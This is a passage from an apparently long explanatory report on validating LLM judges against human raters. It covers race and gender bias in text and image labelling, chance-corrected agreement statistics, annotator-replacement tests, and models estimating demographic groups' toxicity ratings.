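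Group members' descriptions of themselves are a better reference for authenticity. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected such descriptions and used a sentiment classifier to compare how positive they were with personas written by language models. The models' Hispanic personas scored 0.81 on average, compared with 0.48 for what Hispanic participants wrote about themselves. A judge that treats a warm tone as a sign of respect would probably prefer the models' texts to the participants' own.

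### What two women and two men can't reveal

*From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) introduces GenRes, a benchmark (a standard test) for gender bias in stories. A model receives an image and a scenario, then writes about one man and one woman. LLM judges decide which character has higher status, which is the main character, and whether each character has both strengths and weaknesses.

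To validate the judges, two women and two men labelled 100 of the stories. The majority label served as the reference.

| Question | Agreement among the four people (kappa) | Accuracy of GLM-4 9B | Accuracy of Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher status | 0.713 | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| Strengths and weaknesses | 0.710 | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Main character | 0.684 | 69.7% | 68.8% |

The four people agreed fairly well, so a very large split between the women and the men is unlikely. But the panel is too small to show whether women and men in general judge these stories differently. Suppose both women found more high-status female characters than either man did. There are six ways to label two of the four people "women" and the other two "men", and two of those ways put the two highest scorers in the same pair. Chance alone would therefore produce a split this clean, in one direction or the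 other, a third of the time. However many stories the four people labelled, no result from this panel could meet the usual 5% standard for a difference between women and men.

With four women and four men, the most extreme result, in which every woman scores higher than every man or the reverse, would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Detecting a realistic difference takes far more people. Women rated anti-Black posts 0.32 standard deviations higher than men did, and a study would need about 150 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

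Majority voting also produces no result when both women choose one label and both men choose another, which is exactly when gender might matter. The panel can't reliably test for differences by race, and the benchmark includes no non-binary characters, as Xu and Wang acknowledge.

Even judges that match the panel well can differ in the bias they measure. In stories by the small model Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GLM-4 judged men to have higher status more often than women, by 3.0 percentage points, while Mistral's judgements favoured women by 3.5 points. In GPT-4o's stories, both judges' results favoured women, by 13 points with GLM-4 and 25 with Mistral.

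This can happen because accuracy doesn't show which gender the errors favour. Suppose the woman has higher status in 50 stories and the man in the other 50, and a judge gets 18 wrong. If nine errors favour each gender, the judge correctly reports no gap. If all 18 favour women, it reports that the woman has higher status in 68 stories and the man in 32, a gap of 36 points. Developers who use a judge to measure gender bias should therefore report its errors separately for female and male characters.

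### Labelling race and gender in images

Studies of image generators often use vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to count the races and genders shown. On generated images, automated answers can agree closely with people's. In *ContextBias* (2026), three people viewed 1,200 images in sets of ten and answered 23 questions about each set. An automated system agreed with their consensus at a kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.91 between the people.

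Race is usually harder to label than gender. *BiasIG* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 generated images against labels from ten people: three Chinese, two Black, two White, one Latino, one Malaysian and one Indian. The models labelled sex correctly in 87 to 100% of cases and race in 71 to 89%. Further training on FairFace, a collection of photographs, raised the best overall model's accuracy on race from 74% to 99%. FairFace's race labels record how annotators perceived each face, so the model may mainly have learned to apply the annotators' categories.

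Overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to recognize most members of one group. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), two models labelled 73 to 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. If 20 of 100 generated images showed Southeast Asian people, a judge that mislabelled 80% of those 20 would correctly identify only four.

Some of these faces are ambiguous, but ambiguity doesn't explain all the errors. LaViDa-Dream mostly labelled Latino and Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA tended to label them as Indian or White. The two models share an image-processing component and a training method but use different language models. If the faces or their labels were the only problem, both models should have made similar mistakes.

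The choice of judge matters for newer models too. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 to label 16,470 images as showing a stereotyped attribute, its opposite or neither. The two models agreed on only 76 to 78% of the images, though they ranked the types of bias in a similar order. In most of the disagreements, Qwen3-VL chose one of the attributes and GPT-5.4 chose neither. Two installations of Qwen3-VL agreed on 96% of a smaller sample, so a judge can be very consistent and still often disagree with another judge.

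Deciding whether an image follows a stereotype takes more than labelling the people in it. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six image generators prompts about two people, such as a blind person and a nurse, without saying which of them depended on others. Four of the researchers then labelled the resulting photos, storyboards and comics by hand as following the stereotype, reversing it or being neutral.

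Only one person labelled each image, because the labellers had agreed almost perfectly in a pilot (kappa 0.98). But the labels recorded only which character filled the stereotyped role, and a closer look at the images revealed stereotypes that such labels miss. Images of a blind person depending on others showed practical help with everyday tasks, while images of a female nurse depending on others showed emotional vulnerability or reliance on a man.

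A judge's own associations may also affect how it rates a portrayal. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested which personality traits vision-language models attribute to people in images. The models tended to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin and to men, and positive traits to people with lighter skin and to women. The evidence for race is modest because White people scored above average on more than half of the positive traits, and chance alone would produce about half. A developer could still check for this problem by showing the judge the same scene with only the person's skin tone changed.

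### Perceived and self-described identity

These accuracy figures rest on the assumption that people can read race and gender from appearance, which is often false for photographs of real people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) explains that an image can show only perceived gender, and that labels based on perception can misgender the person. The problem is clearest for non-binary people. The vision-language model InternVL2-8B rarely labels anyone non-binary, and people used that label in fewer than 1% of cases in the photo collection FACET. A judge could therefore agree perfectly with such labels and still miss nearly every non-binary person.

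A generated person has no self-described identity, so a researcher who wants to know what viewers will see can reasonably compare a judge's labels with viewers' perceptions. The researcher must still choose which viewers to ask. If Latino viewers recognise some faces as Latino that others see as White, the rest of a panel will usually outvote its only Latino member. When the prompt asks for a Latina doctor, Latina viewers' opinion of the picture matters as well as whether the judge assigns the intended label. A generator that gives every Latina the same stereotyped features could make the judge's task easier and raise its accuracy.

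Removing ambiguous images has a similar effect. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) replaced any image if the annotators were unsure or disagreed about the person's gender, until every image had a unanimous label of male or female. This gives clean data for comparing generators, but it removes the faces a judge is most likely to get wrong.

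To test whether a judge can identify real people's race or gender, researchers need photographs of people who have reported their own race or gender and agreed to this use. Few older collections offer both. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares its own consent-based collection with 27 earlier ones. Only four mention consent, and those with the most detailed image annotations contain no self-reported demographics. A judge tested on such data may have learned how annotators classify strangers. That helps predict viewers' impressions but doesn't establish how the people in the photographs identify themselves.

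## What agreement with human raters shows

The usual defence of LLM judges rests on how often they agree with people. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An LLM judge agrees with human raters about as often as the raters agree with each other.
2. A judge that agrees with raters that often can do their job.
3. So developers can use the judge in place of the raters.

The first premise is true for some tasks and false for others, and researchers can test it. The second is more doubtful, because doing one rater's job is easier than replacing a whole panel. The argument also has no premise about race or gender. To conclude that a judge represents people of different races and genders, a defender has to add that the judge agrees about equally well with each group, which an overall agreement figure can't show.

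### The 2023 result and a newer one

The best-known evidence for the first premise is a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. Six chatbots answered 80 questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. The table shows how often two voters agreed about the chatbots' first answers.

| Votes counted | Expected by chance | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
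| Without ties | 50% | 85% | 81% |
| With ties | 33% | 66% | 63% |

The higher figures exclude ties, and the researchers also counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the order of the two answers. These exclusions removed more than a third of the votes in the comparison between GPT-4 and people. Agreement was also higher when the choice was easier, rising from 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% when one was much better. Any competent judge will therefore score well on a test with many easy choices.

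GPT-4 is long outdated, but newer judges don't always reach similar rates of agreement with people. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) let people submit their own data and choose between two models' analyses of it. When three newer models judged 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the human vote 66.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6%. Guessing would give 50%.

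These results don't show that judges have become worse since 2023, because the task was different and voters had to choose a winner, which kept close calls in the data. Each pair also had only one human vote, from the person who submitted the data, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The results therefore can't confirm or refute the first premise.

Judges and people can disagree for systematic reasons. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the report that the judges considered more correct in 40.5% of these pairs, while the judges chose it in 68 to 78%. The judges may have been wrong about which report was more correct, but a judge could agree with people less often because it is more careful than they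 are.

The disagreements also affected how the 12 models ranked. The judges' rankings had correlations of only 0.455 to 0.643 with the human ranking. Some of that mismatch is noise, because each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 pairs.

### What each statistic leaves out

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labels match. It doesn't account for how likely a match is by chance. If people label 90% of comments harmless, a judge that answers "harmless" every time agrees with them 90% of the time.

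Chance-corrected statistics remove this advantage. The simplest is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. For the judge that always answers "harmless", both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. The same raw agreement can therefore give very different kappas. If two raters agree on 90% of items, kappa is 0.80 when each uses both labels equally often, but only 0.44 when each labels 90% of items harmless.

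Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to ordered scales. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, a near miss can count as a smaller disagreement than a large one.

Majority-vote accuracy is the share of items on which a judge gives the label that most raters chose. It counts a narrow majority the same as a unanimous vote. Among the Black and White raters who judged the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, 25 called it unsafe and 23 did not. If their majority sets the correct answer, a judge that answers "unsafe" gets the same credit as if all 48 had agreed.

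None of these statistics shows which raters disagreed with the judge. A kappa of 0.6 could mean that the judge agrees moderately well with every group of raters, or that it agrees very well with most groups and hardly at all with one.

### When one group supplies most of the raters

Suppose 80% of the raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. One judge matches group A's raters 90% of the time and group B's 60% of the time. Another matches each group's raters 80% of the time.

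| | Group A | Group B | All raters | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven judge | 90% | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| Even judge | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The uneven judge's overall score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%, so a developer who looks only at overall agreement will choose it. Raising agreement with group A by one point increases the overall score as much as raising agreement with group B by four points. A judge that always matches group A but matches group B only 20% of the time would also score 84%.

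Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the difference between groups unless the developer also calculates agreement separately for each group. If chance agreement is 50%, the uneven judge still has the higher overall kappa, at 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the other judge. Its kappa is 0.80 for group A and 0.20 for group B.

The measured gaps between Black and White raters are much smaller than this, often only a few percentage points. But small gaps are even harder to see in overall agreement. If a judge matches group A 60% of the time and group B 57% of the time, its overall score is 59.4%.

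The gap can also be small when the judge never matches one group on the posts where the groups disagree. Suppose groups A and B agree on 90 of 100 posts and give opposite labels to the other ten, and group A supplies 80% of the ratings. A judge that always gives group A's label matches 90% of group B's ratings and 98% of all ratings, but it is wrong about group B on all ten posts where the groups disagree.

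Low agreement with a group doesn't prove that a judge misrepresents it, because the group's members may also disagree with each other. If they agree only 60% of the time, a judge that agrees with them 60% of the time does as well as another member would. Developers therefore need to compare how often a judge agrees with each group to how often that group's members agree with each other.

### Testing a judge against each rater

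An agreement figure alone doesn't tell a developer whether a judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the decision into a statistical test. It needs at least three people to label 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining people agree with the judge, and how many agree with the person left out.
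3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, because a cheap judge can be worth using even if it is slightly worse.
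5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was a set of 120 comparisons from MT-Bench, the source of the 85% figure from 2023. Those comparisons had only about two raters each, so the test may have had too little data to detect a good judge.

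The test treats each rater fairly in turn, but it measures how well the judge matches the other raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when items have fixed labels, the best possible judge always gives the majority's label. This is a problem if the majority belongs to one group. Suppose four members of group A call a post harmless and one member of group B calls it harmful. The table shows how many of the four remaining raters agree with each possible answer when one rater is left out.

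| Person left out | That person's answer | A judge that answers "harmless" | A judge that answers "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member of group A | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| The member of group B | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

If every post divided the raters this way, the judge that always sides with group A would tie with each member of group A and beat the member of group B. The margin would turn the ties into wins, so this judge would pass. The judge that represents group B perfectly would lose to all four members of group A and fail. The test would also treat the member of group B as a poor rater whom the judge could easily replace.

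Calderon and colleagues recognise this limit. They call for other methods for subjective tasks, where disagreement can be worth keeping, and suggest a modified test that gives more weight to minority opinions.

### Testing a judge in mixed panels

The 2025 test requires the same people to label many items, which rarely happens when crowdworkers each label a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement by comparing panels instead of individual raters. Their test, AltRA-Test, has these steps:

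1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw three human labels at random.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three with the judge's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. Add a margin to the mixed panels' alpha, equal to 10% of the disagreement among people, or 0.1 × (1 − α).
6. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed panels' alpha plus the margin is higher than the human panels' alpha in at least 95% of the repeats.

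The margin is wider when people disagree more. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.20, the margin is 0.08, so replacing a person may lower alpha to just above 0.12. If their alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). When each judge used whichever prompt worked best, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably a little too high, because a judge with up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false pass, would produce at least one false pass up to 23% of the time.

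Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed at identifying the star rating in a restaurant review, but none passed at rating the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments. So the first premise of the defence held for some tasks but not for hate speech, one of the tasks where a rater's race is most likely to matter.

Passing the test also means little when the human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, judges that labelled at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets that record preferences between generated images, videos or voices fall below that level.

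### Passing overall and failing within a group

Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters. They simulated panels of ten people from two groups, and each group had its own correct answer for every item. When one group was much larger, a judge that followed it often passed, even if the judge was somewhat less consistent than the people were. Judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they gave that group's answers more reliably than its own members did.

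To fix this, they run the test separately within each group, drawing all three human labels from that group. They tried this on the 350 DICES conversations, with 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Four models passed when all raters were pooled: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Only Gemma passed in all 13 groups. Gemini and Terra failed only among Latine raters, while Luna also failed in two other groups.

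This is good evidence that a combined test can miss a failure within a group, but weaker evidence that these models misjudge what Latine people find unsafe. All the failures were narrow, and even a good judge could easily fail at least one of 13 tests. If the tests were independent and it had a 95% chance of passing each one, it would pass all 13 only 51% of the time.

Differences in data quality may also have contributed. Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including 19 whom the creators of DICES had excluded as careless. The group sizes show that none of those 19 was Latine, while every other racial group included three to six of them. Careless raters lower agreement within a group, which makes it easier for a judge to match a typical member. Latine raters had the highest agreement of the 13 groups, with an alpha of 0.25, so a typical Latine rater was harder to match. Repeating the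 test with the 104 careful raters would show how much of the failure remains.

Most datasets can't support a test like this because it needs at least three raters from the same group for each of about 100 items. The Reddit comments and emails in POPQUORN often have only one Black or Asian rater each.

A second variant of the test addresses flattening. The standard test accepts a judge that makes a panel agree more, which happened in 49 of the 71 passes. Greater agreement is welcome if people disagree by mistake, but if they hold different opinions, it removes real differences. The variant therefore fails any judge that changes agreement by more than the margin in either direction. It needs far more data than the standard test. In simulations with 300 items, judges exactly as reliable as the human raters passed only 52% of the time.

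### One rater or a whole panel

Both tests measure whether a judge can replace one rater among several. Developers usually want to replace all of them, which is a much stronger requirement.

Suppose that for every post, 75% of a group's members choose one label and 25% choose the other. Two random members agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A judge that gives the group's majority label on 75% of the posts also agrees with a random member 62.5% of the time, so it satisfies the first premise of the defence. The table shows how often each labelling method differs from the group's majority label.

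| Who labels the posts | Wrong about the group's majority |
|---|---|
| One member | 25% |
| The judge | 25% |
| Majority of five members | 10% |
| Majority of eleven members | 3% |

Adding human raters to a panel helps because they make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Asking the same model judge eleven times doesn't help if it gives the same answer each time, so a judge can be as good as a single rater and still be much worse than the panel it replaces. The second premise holds only if one rater would have been enough.

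This matters for race and gender because a judge's mistakes may all go in the same direction. If one rater on a panel underestimates how offensive Black people find anti-Black posts, the others can outvote that rater, but if a judge with the same tendency labels the whole dataset, the error affects every such post.

### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Many studies combine the human ratings of each item into one label, such as the median, and measure how well the judge agrees with it. They then compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. This gives the judge an easier target, because a median varies less than a single person's rating.

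Suppose three people rate an item 1, 3 and 5. A judge that answers 3 matches the median and gets a perfect score, although it agrees with only one of them. The person who answered 1 is two points from one colleague and four from the other, so the judge looks better than the people. If the ratings of 1 and 5 came from members of two different groups, the judge matched neither group.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects published results, using ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program). The ratings don't involve race or gender, but the statistical problem is the same for any contested rating.

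To solve this, they compared each person with the median of the other raters, which gave people the same advantage as the judge. The table shows the effect for two judges, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Judge and the median | People with each other | Each person and the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, contested commit messages | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Large, code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

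Both judges appear to beat people in the usual comparison. In the fairer comparison, GPT-4's lead shrinks from about 0.24 to 0.06, which is small enough that it could be due to chance, and Mistral Large scores below people. The original studies had chosen these judges as their best. Across all items, judges chosen this way scored below people in all nine comparisons, though two of the gaps were small or uncertain.

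Looking only at contested items creates another false advantage. Researchers select these items because the raters disagree on them, so the raters will seem unreliable. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo beat people by 0.43. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to select the contested items. That rater beat the others by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on summaries of Python code. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 Turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

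This is a strong check because it shows that an ordinary person can look superhuman by the same method. Claims that a judge is better than people on contested items therefore need a comparison like this one. The more recent models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

### What published studies report

Researchers already rely on LLM judges without this kind of evidence. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that used an LLM to measure social concepts, such as offensiveness or ideology, across a total of 50 tasks.

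For eight of these tasks, the papers reported no validation. For 39, they compared the model's output with a reference, usually human labels. They mostly reported percentage agreement or a correlation, neither of which corrects for agreement by chance. They often didn't describe the raters' expertise, and five papers didn't report how well the raters who produced their reference labels agreed with each other.

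In one case, humans labeled only 50 of 68,000 posts. With one rater per post, 84% agreement on 50 posts has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If ten of the labels came from group B and the judge matched six of them, the margin for that group would be about 30 points. A sample this small can't show whether the judge treats the groups equally.

Vague instructions make agreement even harder to interpret. For 29 of the 50 tasks, the papers described the concept being rated with only a word or short phrase. One prompt called for a judgment on whether a post was offensive but didn't define the term. Raters from different groups might then apply different standards, and the model would apply one of its own. A written definition might reduce the disagreement, or the groups might still differ when applying the same rule.

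Some papers also left out items the model refused to rate. Desai and colleagues point out that this can bias the results if the model refuses more often on sensitive topics. A judge's high agreement score could then exclude many of the posts about race on which groups are most likely to differ.

The review covers every relevant paper in these eight journals, but it doesn't show how common the problems are elsewhere. It also records only what the papers reported, and some researchers may have run checks they didn't publish.

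### Tasks with one shared answer

Agreement with human raters is the right way to evaluate a judge when a task has one correct answer. If a photograph shows a cat, the raters who call it a dog have made a mistake, and a judge doesn't need to represent them.

Omar and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with known contents, to check whether judges that pass AltRA-Test are accurate. People labelled 94% of the photographs correctly on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. For this kind of task, passing a test based on human agreement is a good sign that the judge is accurate.

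Most rating tasks have no answer key, so developers need other signs that a shared answer exists. One sign is that people change their minds when they see a good reason. In the 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's explanation when its judgment differed from their vote. The raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have deferred to the model, but others had probably missed something. A Black rater who finds a joke about lynching unsafe hasn't necessarily missed anything, and a model's explanation is no reason to discard that rating.

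Another sign is high agreement both within and between groups. If members of each group agree with each other but not with other groups, each group may have its own shared answer, and developers should test the judge against each one. If people disagree as much within their group as with people outside it, as the DICES raters nearly did, race and gender explain little of the disagreement, and a single label would misrepresent many people in every group.

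Even when each question has one correct answer, a judge's mistakes can be concentrated on material by or about one group. Suppose 5% of a set of restaurant reviews are in African American English, and a judge gets half of those wrong but every other review right. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%. That figure is high because so few of the reviews are in African American English, and a racially balanced panel of raters wouldn't change it. To find the problem, the developer has to calculate accuracy separately for those reviews.

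## Whether a model can estimate a group's average better than a few people can

Amin and colleagues argue that some tasks don't require the experience of living as a woman or a Black person, which critics of LLM judges often point out that models lack. One such task is estimating what share of women would find a comment toxic. An individual woman knows her own opinion, but she has to guess how many other women share it. A model has to guess too, so researchers can compare the two by how far their guesses are from the true share.

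This is perspective-taking, as opposed to answering under a demographic profile.

### The error of an estimate

As before, f* is the group mean, which here is the true share of the group that finds a comment toxic. Amin and colleagues write each estimate as the true share plus two kinds of error:

f̂ᵢ = f* + μ + rᵢ.

The bias μ is the part of the error that all estimates from the same source share. The remainder rᵢ differs from one estimate to the next and averages zero. V is the variance of the remainder, and γ is the correlation between the remainders of two estimates. If γ is above zero, the estimates tend to miss in the same direction, for example because the people making them follow the same media.

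Averaging k estimates leaves the bias unchanged, because every estimate contains it. The variance of the average comes from k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to γV, divided by k²:

[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

The mean squared error is the squared bias plus this variance:

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Adding estimates from the same source doesn't reduce the bias or γV, which comes from shared mistakes.

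### When one estimate beats one member's label

Suppose a randomly chosen woman labels the comment herself, with 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. Her label has no bias, because its average over all women is exactly f*. But any single label is 0 or 1, which is far from the true share when women disagree. Its variance is f*(1 − f*). One model estimate therefore has a lower expected error than one member's label whenever

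μ² + V < f*(1 − f*).

If 30% of a group object to a comment, one member's label has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that is off by 0.15 on average, with a variance of 0.01, has an expected squared error of 0.15² + 0.01 = 0.0325. That is slightly better than the average of six labels, which has an expected squared error of 0.21 / 6 = 0.035.

The table extends this invented example to larger numbers, assuming that the remainders of the model's runs are uncorrelated. It also includes people who guess the group's share, assuming that their guesses have the same bias as the model's, a variance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.1.

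| Number averaged | Members' own labels | People's guesses | Model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0825 | 0.0325 |
| 5 | 0.0420 | 0.0393 | 0.0245 |
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.0312 | 0.0230 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0285 | 0.0225 |

Running the model more times barely reduces its error, because most of that error is bias. Labels from ten members of the group estimate its average with an error of 0.021, which is lower than the model's error after any number of runs.

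The model's advantage also depends on how divided the group is. If only 2% of the group object to a comment, one member's label has a variance of 0.0196, so it estimates the group's average better than a model with an error of 0.0325. Models help most on contested comments, as long as their bias isn't larger there.

### Three to five women's labels

Amin and colleagues tested this on ratings from *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Duan and colleagues took 120 comments from a public hate-speech dataset. Half were aimed at women and half at men, with equal numbers from the lowest, middle and highest third of predicted toxicity. They asked 546 people to rate 24 comments each, which gave about 55 women's and 54 men's ratings per comment. The share of each group that chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served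 as the true value. Another 258 people guessed these shares without seeing the ratings.

Amin and colleagues recruited 97 non-binary people to do the same two tasks. This gave only about 15 ratings and 3.5 guesses per comment, so the usual description of the data, at least 50 raters per group, is accurate only for women and men.

For all three groups, each of three GPT models had a lower error with a single estimate than one person had with a guess, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

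The comparison with women's own labels is the more impressive result. Beating women at guessing matters less, because a developer who can reach women would normally ask for their own ratings. Duan and colleagues found that, at equal cost, guesses were less accurate than group members' own labels, however many they bought. People guessed too low for toxic comments and too high for harmless ones. Guesses became useful only when group members were expensive to recruit. For example, ten guesses could beat one label if a member's label cost ten times as much as an outsider's guess.

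Amin and colleagues suggest that people guess badly because two errors reinforce each other. A man asked about women's views on harassment may know mostly women who are less sensitive to it than average, and he may also apply his own higher threshold for what counts as harassment. If each error is −0.1, the total bias is −0.2 and its square is 0.04, twice the sum of the two squared errors (0.02). In a model, the first error would come mainly from the training text and the second from later training and the prompt, so they are less likely to point in the same direction.

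This explanation is plausible, but the study measured only total error. People made larger errors when guessing the other gender's ratings, but the increase was smaller when men guessed women's ratings, as in the illustration, than when women guessed men's.

Whether a model guessed better than people also depended on its family and size. Adding definitions of toxicity to the prompt generally helped GPT-OSS models, while adding three rated examples made GPT-5.1 worse. Averaging guesses from different model families helped modestly, but the averages were often worse than the best single model's guesses.

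### Low variance and hidden bias

The study's bias figures average the signed errors over all comments, so a model that is 20 points too high on half of them and 20 points too low on the rest has a reported bias of zero. People's errors on toxic and harmless comments go in opposite directions, so they also partly cancel. The lower bias reported for models therefore doesn't prove that they are less biased on a typical comment. Opposite errors don't cancel in the mean squared errors.

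The signed average is useful for a different question, which is how toxic a group finds a whole set of comments. Amin and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on women's ratings:

| Model | Bias, base | Bias, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.009 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

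The biases are absolute values. Instruction tuning made the estimates much more consistent but moved their average further from the truth. On a single comment, the tuned models still had lower error, because the drop in variance outweighed the added bias.

Over all 120 comments, however, the tuned Gemma model's average was wrong by almost 10 percentage points. If a different woman had labelled each comment, the standard error of their average would have been at most 5 points. Averaging over comments would partly cancel the women's individual errors but not the model's bias. A developer can therefore get a better estimate of women's view of each comment from a model, but a better estimate of how toxic women find the whole set from one woman's label per comment.

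### Narrower and rarer groups

Amin and colleagues used the chatbot conversations in DICES to study race and narrower groups. Nobody had collected people's guesses for these conversations, so the results show where models do worse but not whether people would do better.

GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.1 generally made larger errors for less common groups, and for Black raters than for White raters. Narrowing the group sometimes increased the error too. All 16 models made larger errors for college-educated women than for college-educated people overall, and still larger errors for college-educated Black or Latina women. But several models became more accurate as the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education. Amin and colleagues suggest that the training data may represent these young men well.

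Part of the increase for narrow groups probably comes from having fewer raters, which also distorted comparisons of Black and White raters in POPQUORN. Only 23 of the 104 careful DICES raters are Black, so very few can be college-educated Black women.

The same problem affects the slightly higher error for non-binary people. If 30% of a group find a comment toxic, sampling noise adds about 0.014 to the measured error with 15 raters and 0.004 with 55. That difference could explain a small gap even if the models were no worse at estimating non-binary people's ratings. The comparison between Black and White raters is stronger evidence because the two panels are about the same size.

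### Telling groups apart

A model could estimate women's and men's ratings well by estimating only how toxic people in general find a comment. To test whether a model can estimate how the groups differ, Amin and colleagues subtracted one group's share from the other's for each comment, then correlated the estimated differences with the real ones. A model that gives the same estimate for both groups fails this test, even if its estimates are otherwise accurate.

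| Groups compared | People guessing for their own group | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.265 | 0.343 for the best of 19 |
| Men and non-binary people | 0.312 | 0.053 to 0.075 for three of 19 |
| Women and non-binary people | 0.078 | none clearly different from zero |

For women and men, people and models did about equally well. The highest correlation, 0.353, came from people guessing for the other gender, so belonging to the group gave no clear advantage. All these correlations are low, partly because noise in the ratings limits how high they can be. People guessing for their own group correctly predicted the direction of the difference on 64.9% of the comments.

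According to the study, people were significantly better than most models at estimating the average for men and for non-binary people. But the appendix lists only three such models: DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B with reasoning, and GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort. Their p-values, between 0.020 and 0.030, are weak evidence because the study tested 19 models. All three reasoned before answering, and at low to moderate effort GPT-5.1 did about as well as people. Reasoning may therefore explain the worse estimates as much as a lack of training text about non-binary people does.

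The result for women and non-binary people is harder to interpret. Amin and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely agree, because the differences between them had a standard deviation of only about 0.032. But if 80% of both groups found a comment toxic, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.12 with 55 women and 15 non-binary raters. The 0.032 is probably a variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.18. If so, the test may have failed because there were too few non-binary raters.

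In Piot and Parapar's test of perspective-taking, Llama 3.1 predicted views for women and men that were too similar. It did the same for Black and White raters, but to a lesser degree. Its predictions for those two groups agreed at a kappa of 0.809, compared with 0.760 between the real groups.

### Why reasoning can worsen an estimate

Amin and colleagues found that giving a model more time to reason often made its estimates worse. To find out why, they read some of the models' written reasoning. The models tended to drift from estimating how people would vote to deciding whether the comment met the definition of toxicity.

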